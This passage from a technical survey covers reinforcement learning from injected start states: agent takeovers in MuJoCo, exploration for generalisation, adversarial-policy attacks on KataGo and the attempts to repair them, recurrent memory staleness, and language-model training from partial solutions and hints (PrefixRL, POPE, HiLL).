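| Humanoid | 0.9 → 38.0 | 0.6 → 60.5 | 3.9 → 81.6 | 0.1 → 77.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.8 → 26.9 | 0.3 → 36.9 | 0.0 → 70.1 | 0.6 → 76.2 |
| Hopper | 0.4 → 32.6 | 0.5 → 19.8 | 0.9 → 56.5 | 0.0 → 39.5 |
| Ant | 0.6 → 2.7 | 1.1 → 10.0 | 1.0 → 3.5 | 1.3 → 3.8 |

Humanoid agents trained with PPO failed from 3.9% of their own states but from 81.6% of other PPO agents' states. The failure rate could be even higher when the states came from a different algorithm's agents. TD3 agents failed from 96.2% of the Humanoid states produced by the PPO agents that tolerate small observation errors. That tolerance helped little, since another agent's states usually differ from an agent's own by more than a small error. Failure rates also varied widely. For SAC on Humanoid, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points,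 almost as large as the average.

Lan and colleagues watched the SAC agents run and found that each one kept its upper body in a particular posture. One might run with an arm held out and another with its body twisted. An agent that takes over from another has to shift from the other agent's posture to its own without losing its balance, which it has rarely or never practiced. The researchers also plotted the states of six Humanoid agents on a two-dimensional map, and the six sets hardly overlapped.

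The rewards fit this explanation, since the agents could run well once they were back in their own posture. On Humanoid, a SAC agent that survived the takeover earned about as much over the next 500 steps as the agent it had replaced (2,733 versus 2,743), while one that failed earned 319.

Ant was the easy case because a four-legged body stays up in almost any posture, which gives an agent time to correct an unfamiliar one. A policy can therefore cope with states far from its own if the task tolerates a few wrong actions. The bound for imitation learning also depends on this tolerance, measured by how much a single mistake worsens the result when an expert takes over afterward.

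### Restarting from the agent's own past

One remedy is to train an agent from states that other agents reached. Lan and colleagues started about 90% of a SAC agent's training runs from states that other SAC agents had produced. Using states from only one other agent made the results on Humanoid worse, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's way of moving. Using states from 16 agents helped a great deal, but all 16 had to be trained first.

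*Self-Trajectory Augmentation*, the method that needs less computation, starts some training runs from states the agent reached earlier in training. The program saves a state if the agent went on to earn a high reward over the next 50 steps. To choose a starting state, it draws five saved states and takes the one with the lowest predicted future reward. These runs are short because most failures happen soon after a takeover.

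That choice relies on a pattern in SAC's predictions. On Humanoid, the average prediction was 590 in the agent's own states, about 305 in states from other SAC agents that it handled successfully, and 103 in those from which it fell. The predictions were too low for many states the agent could handle, but they still partly distinguished those states from ones where it would fall. The Amidar network's predictions were instead too high.

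The table gives failure rates on Humanoid in percent, with states from two kinds of stranger.

| How SAC was trained | SAC strangers | Error-tolerant PPO strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal starts only | 38.0 | 83.8 |
| With starts from 1 other agent | 55.7 | 90.8 |
| With starts from 16 other agents | 13.2 | 58.1 |
| With its own old states, chosen at random | 19.7 | 64.2 |
| With its own old states, lowest prediction of five | 5.8 | 25.2 |

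States from an agent's own past can substitute for states that other policies reached, because the agent moves differently at different stages of training. Its old states include postures it no longer uses. After training from these old states, the agents still ran in a single posture, but they were much better at returning to it.

The method did not harm ordinary performance. With the same three million training steps, the average reward from the normal start rose from 5,650 to 5,899 on Humanoid and changed little on Walker2d and Hopper. Failure rates from the normal start fell slightly on Humanoid and Walker2d, and from 5.8% to 0.4% on Hopper. Lan and colleagues applied the method only to SAC, the best of their four algorithms at taking over, and report no results for the method on Ant.

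On Hopper, the simplest body, starting from states that 16 other agents had reached worked better than starting from states in the agent's own past. Sixteen agents may be enough to cover most ways of hopping on one leg, but not most ways of running on two.

The best source of start states also depends on who will share the task. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) proposes training a program that will cooperate with people from states reached in games between two people. It warns, however, that a person and a program playing together may reach different states than two people would, in which case the program would become robust to the wrong ones.

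### Practicing in more of the reachable states

If every test start is reachable from the training starts, so is every state that can follow it. A lookup table with the optimal action for every reachable state would then pass the test, so success may come from coverage alone. A policy must generalize to succeed from starts that no sequence of actions could reach in training.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested reachable and unreachable starts in a small grid of four rooms. The learner trained on 40 starts, each with its own doorways, goal, position and direction. For the reachable test, the researchers kept the doorways and goals from training but moved the learner. For the unreachable test, they also changed the doorways to a layout that never occurred in training.

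The researchers never reset the learner to the middle of an attempt. The learner updated its network from a record of everything it had done, and the researchers varied how long it kept exploring at random, from the first 50,000 steps to all 500,000. Longer exploration put more varied states into the record. Over 100 runs per setting, longer exploration barely changed the score on the training starts but raised the score on both tests.

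The benefit lasted only while training continued to include the varied states. In a million-step run with exploration only in the first half, test performance began to fall in the second half as ordinary experience filled the recorded data. Sampling all recorded state-action pairs with equal frequency prevented the decline.

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses a cross-shaped grid with a goal at the center to explain why practice in reachable states can help in unreachable ones. Each of four training tasks starts on a different arm and has its own background color. If the policy only ever sees the direct path from each start, the color perfectly predicts the right action. The policy may then learn to go down whenever the background is blue, which doesn't help when the background is purple. If it also practices on the other arms, the same color goes with different correct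 actions, so the policy has to use its position instead.

The Explore-Go method begins each training attempt with an exploration phase of random length. The main policy takes over wherever that phase ends and learns only from what happens afterward. This resembles jump-start reinforcement learning, except that the first phase is meant to add variety rather than make progress toward the goal. In the cross-shaped grid, ordinary PPO solved the training tasks but often failed when the background color was new. Explore-Go learned more slowly and ended with a similar training score, but did significantly better with new colors.

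The results were much less clear in Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. The policy trained on 200 levels and was tested on others. Explore-Go appeared to help in three games and to hurt slightly in two, with no clear difference in the other eleven. The three games where it helped all contain objects that move by themselves, so the state changes even if the player stays in one area. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy rarely found interesting new states in the other games. Exploration also used up steps that the main policy could have learned from.

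Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested actual restarts and measured the policy in every state, not only at the start. Their four-room grid had a goal worth 5 points ten steps from the start and another worth 10 points seventeen steps away, and a third of all moves went in an unintended direction. The learner restarted in state s with probability

μ(s) = (1 / n(s)) / Σ (1 / n(s′))

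where n(s) is the number of visits to s so far and the sum runs over all visited states. A state with 10 visits is therefore ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 100. To measure the policy everywhere, they compared its value V in each state with the best achievable value V*:

√( Σ (V(s) − V*(s))² )

Over 100 runs, restarts improved the policy across much more of the grid than training from the true start alone, and about as much as starting in every state equally often. But none of the methods came close to the optimal values, even in this tiny task. Jordan and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the learner kept its updates the same size throughout. The improvement is also little evidence about transfer, because the restarts let the learner practice in those states directly.

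### Repairing a weakness in KataGo

Go offers a test of how a policy handles positions that another policy leads it into, which is the direction that matters for training from injected states. KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human on average, learns mainly by playing against itself. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Amateurs can beat this opponent, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo by steering play into a rare kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

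*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's training run began 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this kind from December 2022 onward. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. These start states are injected, but the trained system is tested in complete games, where it has to handle whatever positions arise from the opening onward.

After the training, the original opponent stopped winning. But it began to win again when researchers trained it further against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the table, search is the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. About 64 is enough for superhuman play.

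| KataGo version | Opponent | Search | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New, using an unrelated weakness | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Trained further again | 65,536 | 56% |

Before the May 2024 version, KataGo's developer had added training positions from both of the opponents that beat the December 2023 version. From each addition, KataGo learned to handle the known positions when they came up in its own games, but it didn't learn the general idea that would also cover variants. The variants differ in the size and arrangement of the stones, and Tseng and colleagues note that people find these differences subtle and the variants no harder to defend.

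A second experiment suggests that handwritten start positions were not the reason the repair stayed narrow. Tseng and colleagues had a copy of KataGo play complete games against the current opponent, so that it reached the difficult positions through its own moves. These games made up 18% of its training, a far larger share than in the official run. Over nine rounds, they trained the copy against the latest opponent and then the opponent against the improved copy.

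The final program beat all the earlier opponents, usually losing only a few percent of games. The ninth opponent, trained with about a quarter of the program's training compute, still won 42% of games at a search of 65,536. A separately trained opponent needed less than 5% of that compute to win 81% of games at a search of 512, but won only 4% at 4,096. Natural states did not remove the problem either. The program seems to have lacked varied training positions more than positions it had reached itself.

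The weakness persisted in a different kind of network. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program that used a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network, and an adapted opponent beat it in 78% of games. They also cite another group's work, in which a network combining the two designs was more robust but still vulnerable.

The repairs did increase the compute needed for an attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggests that with much more training of this kind, finding a winning opponent could eventually take too much compute. The obstacle is finding enough different weaknesses to train on. In the nine-round experiment, training the opponents took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them.

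### When the restored memory belongs to an older network

Some policies carry a memory from one step to the next. A *recurrent* network stores this memory as a list of numbers that it updates at every step, and those numbers are part of the state. A reset can restore the environment exactly and still leave the policy with a memory it would not have formed itself.

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019) studied this problem in R2D2, an Atari agent that learns from recorded stretches of earlier play. R2D2 doesn't restart the game, but its network has to start in the middle of a recording, so it needs an initial memory.

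When training starts partway through a recorded game, one option is to give the network a blank memory. But the network would normally have a blank memory only at the start of a game, so it may learn to do without its memory and miss connections between distant events. The other option is to save the memory with the recording and restore it. This works badly if the network has changed a lot since then, because the same numbers may no longer mean the same thing. For example, an older version might have set one number to 1 after picking up a key, while the current version uses 0 for that. With the old memory restored, the current network would act as if it had no key. Kapturowski and colleagues call this problem *recurrent state staleness*.

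Their remedy is a *burn-in* period. The network first processes an earlier part of the recording without updating its parameters, to rebuild the memory with its current parameters. It then trains only on the rest. Salimans and Chen did the same when they started their agent in the middle of a demonstration. R2D2 scored four times as high as the previous best agent on a standard set of 57 Atari games and exceeded human level in 52 of them, although those scores reflect the whole system and not burn-in alone.

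Burn-in corrects the network's memory, but the recorded screens and actions still come from an older policy, and the current one might never have produced them. A trainer who restores simulator states can do the same by saving the observations that led to each state and having the current network process them before it acts. Without those observations, the policy has the same problem as the one in Pitfall's look-alike rooms.

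## Does a language model trained from partial solutions improve without them?

Two studies from January 2026 found that a language model that practices finishing partial solutions to math problems also gets better at solving whole problems. In one of them, the model improved even when it trained only on partial solutions. The transfer was slow when every training attempt started near the end of a solution. The two studies explain the transfer differently.

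### How a partial solution restores the training signal

GRPO and similar methods credit each answer with its reward minus the group's average, so a group of failures produces no update. If k of the G answers in a group are right, the right answers receive a total credit of

k · (1 − k/G)

and the wrong answers receive the same amount with a minus sign. In a group of eight, this comes to 0 with no right answers, 0.875 with one, 2 with four, and 0 again with eight. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, uses similar reasoning to argue that the most useful problems are those a model solves about half the time.

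If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer. If giving the model the first part of a correct solution raises its success rate to 30%, then 94% of groups will contain a right answer, nearly always alongside wrong answers to compare it with.

Many problems give a model no training signal because none of its attempts succeed. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, made 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used training set and solved fewer than half of the problems even once.

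They first tried to restore the signal without partial solutions. Rewarding the model for more varied token choices, or allowing larger updates toward rare successes, made its choices increasingly random, and it solved few additional problems. Rewarding the model whenever at least one answer in a group was right did not help, because a group with no right answer still earns no reward.

### PrefixRL's objective and its guarantee

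Setlur and colleagues call their method *PrefixRL*. For each problem x they store one correct solution y, and they look for the policy that maximizes

Σ J(π; x) + Σ J(π; x plus the first h tokens of y)

The first sum runs over the original problems and the second over the prefixed ones. In both, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. The researchers cut each stored solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They place each prefix at the start of the model's answer, as if the model had written it, and apply loss masking.

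Adding start states can change which policy scores best, as in the example of the two identical-looking rooms. Setlur and colleagues prove that adding partial solutions can't do this if every stored solution is correct and some policy available to the learner writes all of them with certainty. That policy would solve every original problem and finish every prefix, so with 1,000 original problems and 3,000 prefixed ones, it would score 4,000, the maximum. Any other policy that scores 4,000 must also solve every original problem every time.

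The assumption is plausible for a large network, which can memorize 1,000 solutions. But the theorem applies only to the best possible policy, and real training stops well short of that. During training, an update could raise the objective by improving success from every prefix by 10 percentage points while lowering success on the original problems by 20 points.

The proof also needs the original problems in the objective. Without them, a policy that solves every prefixed problem but always fails from the beginning would have a perfect score. The theorem therefore can't explain gains from training on prefixed problems alone, as Setlur and colleagues acknowledge.

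A further theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

√(KL(μ, π₀) / T) + √(log(T · |F| / δ) / N)

with probability 1 − δ. Here T is the number of updates, N the number of completions per update, and |F| the number of candidate value functions. KL(μ, π₀) measures how far the starting model π₀ is from μ, the policy that writes the stored solutions. Four times as many updates halve the first term.

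Setlur and colleagues note that if the starting model finds each solution within R attempts, the KL term grows only with the logarithm of R, so it is about 14 for a million attempts. This figure applies when μ is the starting model's whole range of correct answers. The theorem instead assumes that μ always produces one particular text, in which case the appendix defines the KL term as that text's average negative log-probability under the starting model. For a text of 10,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each, the term would be about 2,200, and the bound would require far more updates.

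The proof also uses a different algorithm from the experiments. The proof's version fits a value function, draws new prefixes throughout training, and takes the stored solution's next token half the time.

Finally, Setlur and colleagues construct a worst case resembling the corridor of doors, where only one sequence of H binary choices earns a reward. PrefixRL learns this sequence far faster than ordinary training does, but the example supplies it with the correct sequence. Finding that sequence by random sampling would take about a billion attempts when H = 30.

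### Training only on prefixed problems

To isolate backward transfer, Setlur and colleagues removed the original problems from training. They trained the model only on prefixes within a chosen range of lengths, then tested it at every length, including no prefix.

When training included fairly short prefixes, accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then at shorter ones, and finally on the original problems. With only very long prefixes, accuracy on the original problems took much longer to improve, but the gain was measurable after 800 training steps, compared with the 400 steps used in the main PrefixRL runs.

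The model never trained from the bare question, so its improvement there meets the definition of backward transfer. This does not show that the model learned to begin its solutions better, because a language model, like the lookup table in the corridor, could gain just by finishing more reliably when it happens to begin well. Only the experiments on strategies can provide evidence about the early part of the answer.

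The researchers repeated the test with Llama as the learner and prefixes written by Qwen. Training that included moderately long prefixes again improved performance without a prefix. When most of the prefixes were long, Llama improved only slightly on shorter prefixes and on the original problems, even after 800 steps. A long Qwen prefix puts Llama in a state it would almost never reach on its own, and training there gives it little practice with the earlier part of the solution.

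### PrefixRL's results on whole problems

For the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had first fine-tuned on long reasoning examples. Llama had failed all 512 attempts at each of the 1,000 training problems. Training included the original problems, and they tested the models without prefixes.

The best alternative to PrefixRL was supervised fine-tuning on the stored solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. With equal computation, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen. PrefixRL reached the same accuracy as the alternative with about half the computation, even counting the computation used to find the solutions.

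PrefixRL also improved results on competitions outside the training set. Llama's *pass@1*, its average success rate on a single attempt, rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, pass@1 rose from 29.2% to 49.4%.

Setlur and colleagues do not name the model that scored 38.2%. The accompanying plot compares PrefixRL with ordinary reinforcement learning, so that is the most likely baseline. They report that PrefixRL scored 12 points higher on the same test than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, about half its advantage over the 38.2% model. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 12 points is between three and four problems.

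A higher pass@1 could come entirely from problems that the model already solved occasionally. Setlur and colleagues therefore also measured *pass@32*, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a training problem succeeds. Pass@32 kept rising with PrefixRL but mostly leveled off with the other methods, which suggests that the model trained with PrefixRL began to solve additional problems.

Some of those problems may have been hard only because the model ran out of tokens. Training capped answers at 16,384 tokens, and PrefixRL made the model's answers shorter. Qu and colleagues warn that a tight limit can make an easy problem look hard, so they allowed up to 32,000 tokens when they chose their hard problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026) concludes that reinforcement learning in general mostly helps models finish their answers and succeed more reliably, and rarely lets them solve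 problems they couldn't solve before.

### Prefixes from another model family

Qwen's solutions worked about as well for training Llama as Llama's own did, both on the training problems and on AIME. Qwen also needed fewer attempts to find a correct solution. The training results come from the full method, which includes the original problems. That may be why they look better than the results of the test with long Qwen prefixes alone.

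Llama's solutions helped Qwen less than Qwen's helped Llama, and they took more computation to find. Setlur and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's solutions contain more useful intermediate steps. This is plausible, but both the learner and the source of the prefixes changed between the two experiments. The comparison therefore can't separate the quality of the prefixes from how well they suit the learner.

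Beliaev independently compared PrefixRL with ordinary GRPO on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, using solutions by DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. With equal training computation, GRPO solved 30.1% of a set of hard held-out problems and PrefixRL solved 36.2%. On MATH-500, a standard set of easier problems, GRPO scored 63.7% and PrefixRL scored 65.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

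These gains are much smaller than those Setlur and colleagues reported. Beliaev trained for only one pass over the data, with ordinary GRPO, and used PrefixRL as the baseline for a new method that adjusts the prefix length during training. That method reached 48.2% on the held-out set. Without any prefix, its final model also solved about 17% of the problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts.

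### POPE: the shortest prefix that helps

In Privileged On-Policy Exploration (*POPE*), Qu and colleagues test several evenly spaced prefixes of a solution, rather than choosing cut points at random, and keep the shortest one from which the starting model succeeds at least once. If none works, they pick a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. A longer prefix would make success easier but leave less of the problem for the model to practice on.

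The solutions come from people or, in some cases, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. POPE puts the partial solution in the prompt and tells the model to study it and continue from where it stops. The model then starts a new answer, so the partial solution is extra information in the prompt, not a reset to the middle of the model's own answer. Because the model writes every token of the answer, there is no prefix in it to mask.

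Training uses equal numbers of guided and unguided problems. Qu and colleagues chose 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They also tried adding easier problems, because ordinary training sets mix easy and hard ones. The table gives success rates without guidance, in percent.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
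|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard + 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%, more than one might expect from the zero-signal argument. The starting model also solved some of these problems when the researchers tested it again, so failing 128 times does not prove that a model can never succeed, and a long training run gives it many more chances. POPE added only about two percentage points to pass@1 but nearly ten to pass@16, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least occasionally.

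Guidance made a much larger difference to pass@1 on the hard set when the training set included 1,000 easy problems. The score was 2.2% without guidance and 14.0% with it. Qu and colleagues attribute the low score to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of the others. They also saw interference with just two problems, when adding an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one. Adding a related easy problem instead helped slightly.

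The hard set consists of training problems, so AIME and HMMT are a better test of general ability. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, POPE made almost no difference on AIME but added 3.4 points on HMMT. Most of the improvement on AIME came from the easy problems.

Supervised fine-tuning led to a lower pass@1 on the hard set than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. Pass@1 was 2.0% after fine-tuning on complete solutions and 5.1% after fine-tuning on the same short prefixes, each followed by a successful continuation by the model. Fine-tuning on complete solutions also lowered the AIME score to 33.9%.

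Other researchers have not been able to reproduce POPE exactly. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes that POPE's procedure for selecting prefix lengths is not public, and compares its own method with a version of POPE that uses fixed lengths.

### Do guided answers pass through states the model can reach alone?

Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to overlap between the states a model reaches with and without guidance. Guidance puts the model in a state from which it sometimes succeeds, and training makes it succeed more reliably from there. Reasoning models often recheck an earlier step, restate the problem or start again, so a guided attempt also passes through states that an unguided attempt could reach, and the model learns to succeed from those as well. To solve the original problem without guidance, it then needs only to reach one of these states.

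The researchers treat two different texts as nearly the same state if they produce similar activity inside the network, which can happen when both have established the same facts. An unguided answer could therefore overlap with a guided one even though the two would never match word for word.

A second training run tested the explanation by changing the instruction. The new prompt told the model to use the partial solution silently and begin with the next step, without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. Compared with training under the normal instruction, the model solved more problems when given a partial solution, but its pass@32 without one was lower.

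This is the most direct evidence for the overlap account, because the researchers changed how much the model restated and then measured the effect on transfer. It shows that what the model writes after the guidance affects how much it learns for the original problem. But besides reducing backtracking, the new instruction trained the model to write answers that make sense only next to the partial solution, and to depend on information that would later be missing. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures that dependence as *hint reliance*.

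A formula in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) helps to show why this matters. Suppose the model writes an answer with extra information in the prompt and training gives that answer a credit of A. For a small update of size η, the log-probability of the same answer without the extra information changes by about

η · A · ⟨G₀, G₁⟩

G₁ and G₀ are the gradients of the answer's log-probability with and without the information, and the angle brackets denote their dot product. The dot product is positive if a parameter change that makes the answer more likely in one case also makes it more likely in the other. Training on a successful answer generated with the information then makes that answer more likely without it too, and training on a failed one makes it less likely.

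An answer that restates the guidance could also serve as a complete answer to the original problem. If the answer instead begins with step five, it is incomplete without the guidance, so the gradients from training with and without guidance are probably less similar. Forbidding restatement could therefore weaken transfer through the shared parameters even if it didn't change which states the model visits.

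Qu and colleagues also compare the two trained models' answers to one problem, finding the smallest upper bound on a sum of fractions. The partial solution proposes a sequence in which each number is a fixed multiple of the previous one. Without guidance, the model trained with the normal instruction produced the related idea of making some numbers much smaller than others. The model trained with the new instruction tried making all the numbers equal. Neither used the proposed sequence, and one example is weak evidence about the other problems.

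### Does training change how the model begins?

Setlur and colleagues argue that overlap cannot be the whole explanation if it only helps the model finish from states it already reaches. The model's first steps on the original problem should then stay the same. They looked for changes in those steps by tracking which strategies the model mentioned.

For each of two hard problems, they trained the model only on prefixes of a single stored solution, each containing more than 40% of the solution's tokens. They then counted keywords for particular strategies in the model's continuations of those prefixes and in the early part of its answers when it was given the problem without a prefix.

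In one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which describes what combinations of connections are possible in a network. At first, about 90% of the continuations mentioned it too. That share fell steadily during training, while mentions of a theorem by Dirichlet rose from below 2%. The same shift appeared when the model answered the question without a prefix, although it never trained that way. In the other problem, more than 90% of the prefixes lacked the tracked keyword, but the keyword's frequency in answers with a prefix and in answers without one still rose and fell together.

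A lookup table could not change in this way, so the result is evidence that shared parameters play a role. In the Erdős–Gallai case, the model also was not simply copying the prefixes, because it switched from a strategy they contained to a different one.

The results on these two problems show that training on later states can change how a model begins, but two problems are too few to estimate how often this happens. A keyword is also a rough measure of strategy, since an answer can mention a theorem without using it. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the accuracy gain came from the change in strategy.

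### Three problems in pairs

In another experiment, the researchers could control how the problems were related. They put one problem and its full solution in the model's context, then trained the model to solve a different problem that followed. They again masked the supplied solution to keep it out of the update.

One of the three problems is to find how many games each team in a two-division league must play for all teams to play the same number. Another is about friendships among 300 people, and the third is about the shadow of a sphere. The league and friendship problems are both about counting connections in a network, while the sphere problem is unrelated.

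The model trained on the league problem with the solved friendship problem in its context. After training, its pass@4 was 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which it had never trained to solve. Ordinary training on the league problem alone raised pass@4 on that problem to only 18%, with little improvement on the friendship problem. Swapping the roles of the two problems gave a similar benefit. Putting an unrelated solved problem in the context gave no clear advantage over ordinary training.

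The probability the model gave to the text of the friendship solution hardly changed, and the model tended to reach the right answer in different words, so it had not simply memorized the solution. Setlur and colleagues conclude that training with a related problem in the context changes internal representations that both problems use.

However, the model also learned the league problem much better when its context included the friendship solution. A model that solves one network problem 63% of the time might do well on a similar one regardless of how it learned the first. Separating these explanations would require comparing models that are equally good at the league problem but were trained with and without the extra context.

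The experiment includes only one related pair, and its difficulty is uncertain. According to the main text, the starting model's pass@32 was below 1% on all three problems, but the appendix lists pass@16 values from 0.063 to 0.119. If those are fractions, the model already solved each problem at least once in 6% to 12% of sets of 16 attempts. The experiment also supplies a complete solution to a different problem, so it is only an analogy for starting partway through a solution to the same problem.

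### How far the explanations differ

The two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Amrith Setlur is a lead author of both, and both treat similar internal representations as similar states. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model working from a prefix may backtrack into representations close to those it has when it starts from the bare question. This overlap could work together with shared parameters, since backtracking could give the model useful practice and the parameters could carry what it learns over to similar texts.

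The POPE and PrefixRL experiments also need different explanations. Half of POPE's training starts from the unguided problem, so once better continuations produce a few unguided successes, ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen the openings that led to them. PrefixRL's experiment with only prefixed problems never trains from the unguided problem, so any change in the openings must come from training that starts at later states.

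Beliaev's simpler explanation is that finishing a solution takes the same algebra, case analysis and checking as writing one from the beginning, so practicing these skills should help anywhere. This explanation requires neither restarts nor a shared strategy. The gains on AIME and HMMT fit it, since the training did not include those contests.

But general skills probably don't account for all of the transfer. In the paired experiment, they should have carried over between unrelated problems too, but the extra benefit appeared only with the related pair. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) also found limited transfer when it trained models with hints in the prompt, either pseudocode or the name of the key algorithmic idea. These models took 60 to 70 steps to reach a level of success on the training problems that took 170 steps without hints. At that level, they did about as well on closely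 related problems as the model trained without hints, but worse on more distant ones.

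## What predicts whether a gain survives removal of the prefix?

A gain is most likely to survive if training withdraws the prefix as the model improves, so that the model ends up practicing from the bare question. How much a prefix or hint raises reward during training is a poor predictor. A more direct measure, *hint reliance*, compares how likely the model's correct answers are with and without the hint. It has helped researchers choose better hints, but its mathematical guarantee provides almost no information about long answers.

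### Hint reliance

Some hints suggest an idea the model could have had by itself, while others carry out the hard step. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* defines the hint reliance of an answer y as

ρ(y) = log P(y | question and hint) − log P(y | question)

If the hint makes an answer ten times as likely, ρ is log 10, or about 2.3. Let ρ without an argument be the average over the correct answers the model writes with the hint. Let p_h and p be the model's success rates with and without the hint.

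The probability of writing a particular correct answer is the success rate times that answer's share of all correct answers. For each correct answer, therefore,

ρ(y) = log(p_h / p) + log(share with hint / share without hint)

Averaging over the correct answers written with the hint gives

ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL

where KL is the divergence between the two distributions of correct answers. It is never negative, so ρ is at least log(p_h / p). Rearranging gives

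p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ)

Suppose the model succeeds half the time with a hint. If ρ = 2, the bound guarantees a success rate of only about 0.07 without the hint. If ρ = 0.2, it guarantees about 0.41.

The same reasoning applies to a prefix at the start of the model's own answer. The continuation has the same probability whether the trainer or the model wrote the prefix, so the reliance of the whole answer is simply −log P(prefix | question). The bound becomes

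p ≥ p_h · P(prefix | question)

Without the prefix, the model can still succeed by writing the prefix itself and then finishing as it did in training. If the prefix has 1,000 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.8, the chance of writing the whole prefix is about 1 in 10⁹⁷. The model's overall success rate may be far higher, because other openings can also lead to a correct answer.

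### Why the guarantee is weak

Both success rates in the bound belong to the current policy. If the bound guarantees 0.41, the model already solves the problem at least 41% of the time without the hint, before any training on it. Such a problem would seldom need a hint, since eight attempts would all fail at most 1.5% of the time. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a hint that raises the rate to one half must have a reliance of at least log 500, or about 6.2. So the hints that help most on hard problems must have high reliance.

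Training on a hinted answer may still make the same answer more likely without the hint. Whether it does depends on how similar the gradients with and without the hint are, which the bound doesn't include. Low reliance makes this transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

The bound also weakens as answers get longer, because ρ sums a difference over every token. If the hint raises each token's log-probability by an average of 0.01, an answer of 2,000 tokens has ρ = 20. With p_h = 0.5, the bound then guarantees a success rate of only about one in a billion.

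In practice, the researchers divide each answer's reliance by its length so that long answers don't automatically score worse. In this example, the result is 0.01. The normalized number can rank hints, but it no longer bounds the success rate, so putting 0.01 into the formula in place of 20 gives 0.495, which is not a valid guarantee.

### Training a second model to write hints

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* uses the normalized number in a method called *HiLL*. When all eight of the model's attempts at a problem fail, a second model reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four short hints. The first model tries the problem eight times with each hint. If a share p_h of those attempts succeeds, the hint's score is

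[1 − p_h⁸ − (1 − p_h)⁸] · exp(−ρ̂ / 0.3)

Here ρ̂ is the normalized reliance, with negative values counted as zero. The first factor is the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers, a mix GRPO needs in order to learn. The second factor lowers a hint's score when the answers depend heavily on it. The first model trains on its attempts with the best hint, and the second model trains on the scores of its four hints.

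The closest earlier method comes from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model uses hints of varying strength, derived from a reference solution, only on problems that otherwise give no learning signal. The table gives average accuracy in percent, measured without hints.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Self-hinting | HiLL without the reliance factor | HiLL |
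|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, other subjects | 22.5 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 37.8 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | 46.7 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 51.0 |

The reliance factor improved all four averages, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Reliance rose steadily during training without the factor and stayed low with it. But the researchers report only the best checkpoint from each run and no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Each HiLL training step also took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step.

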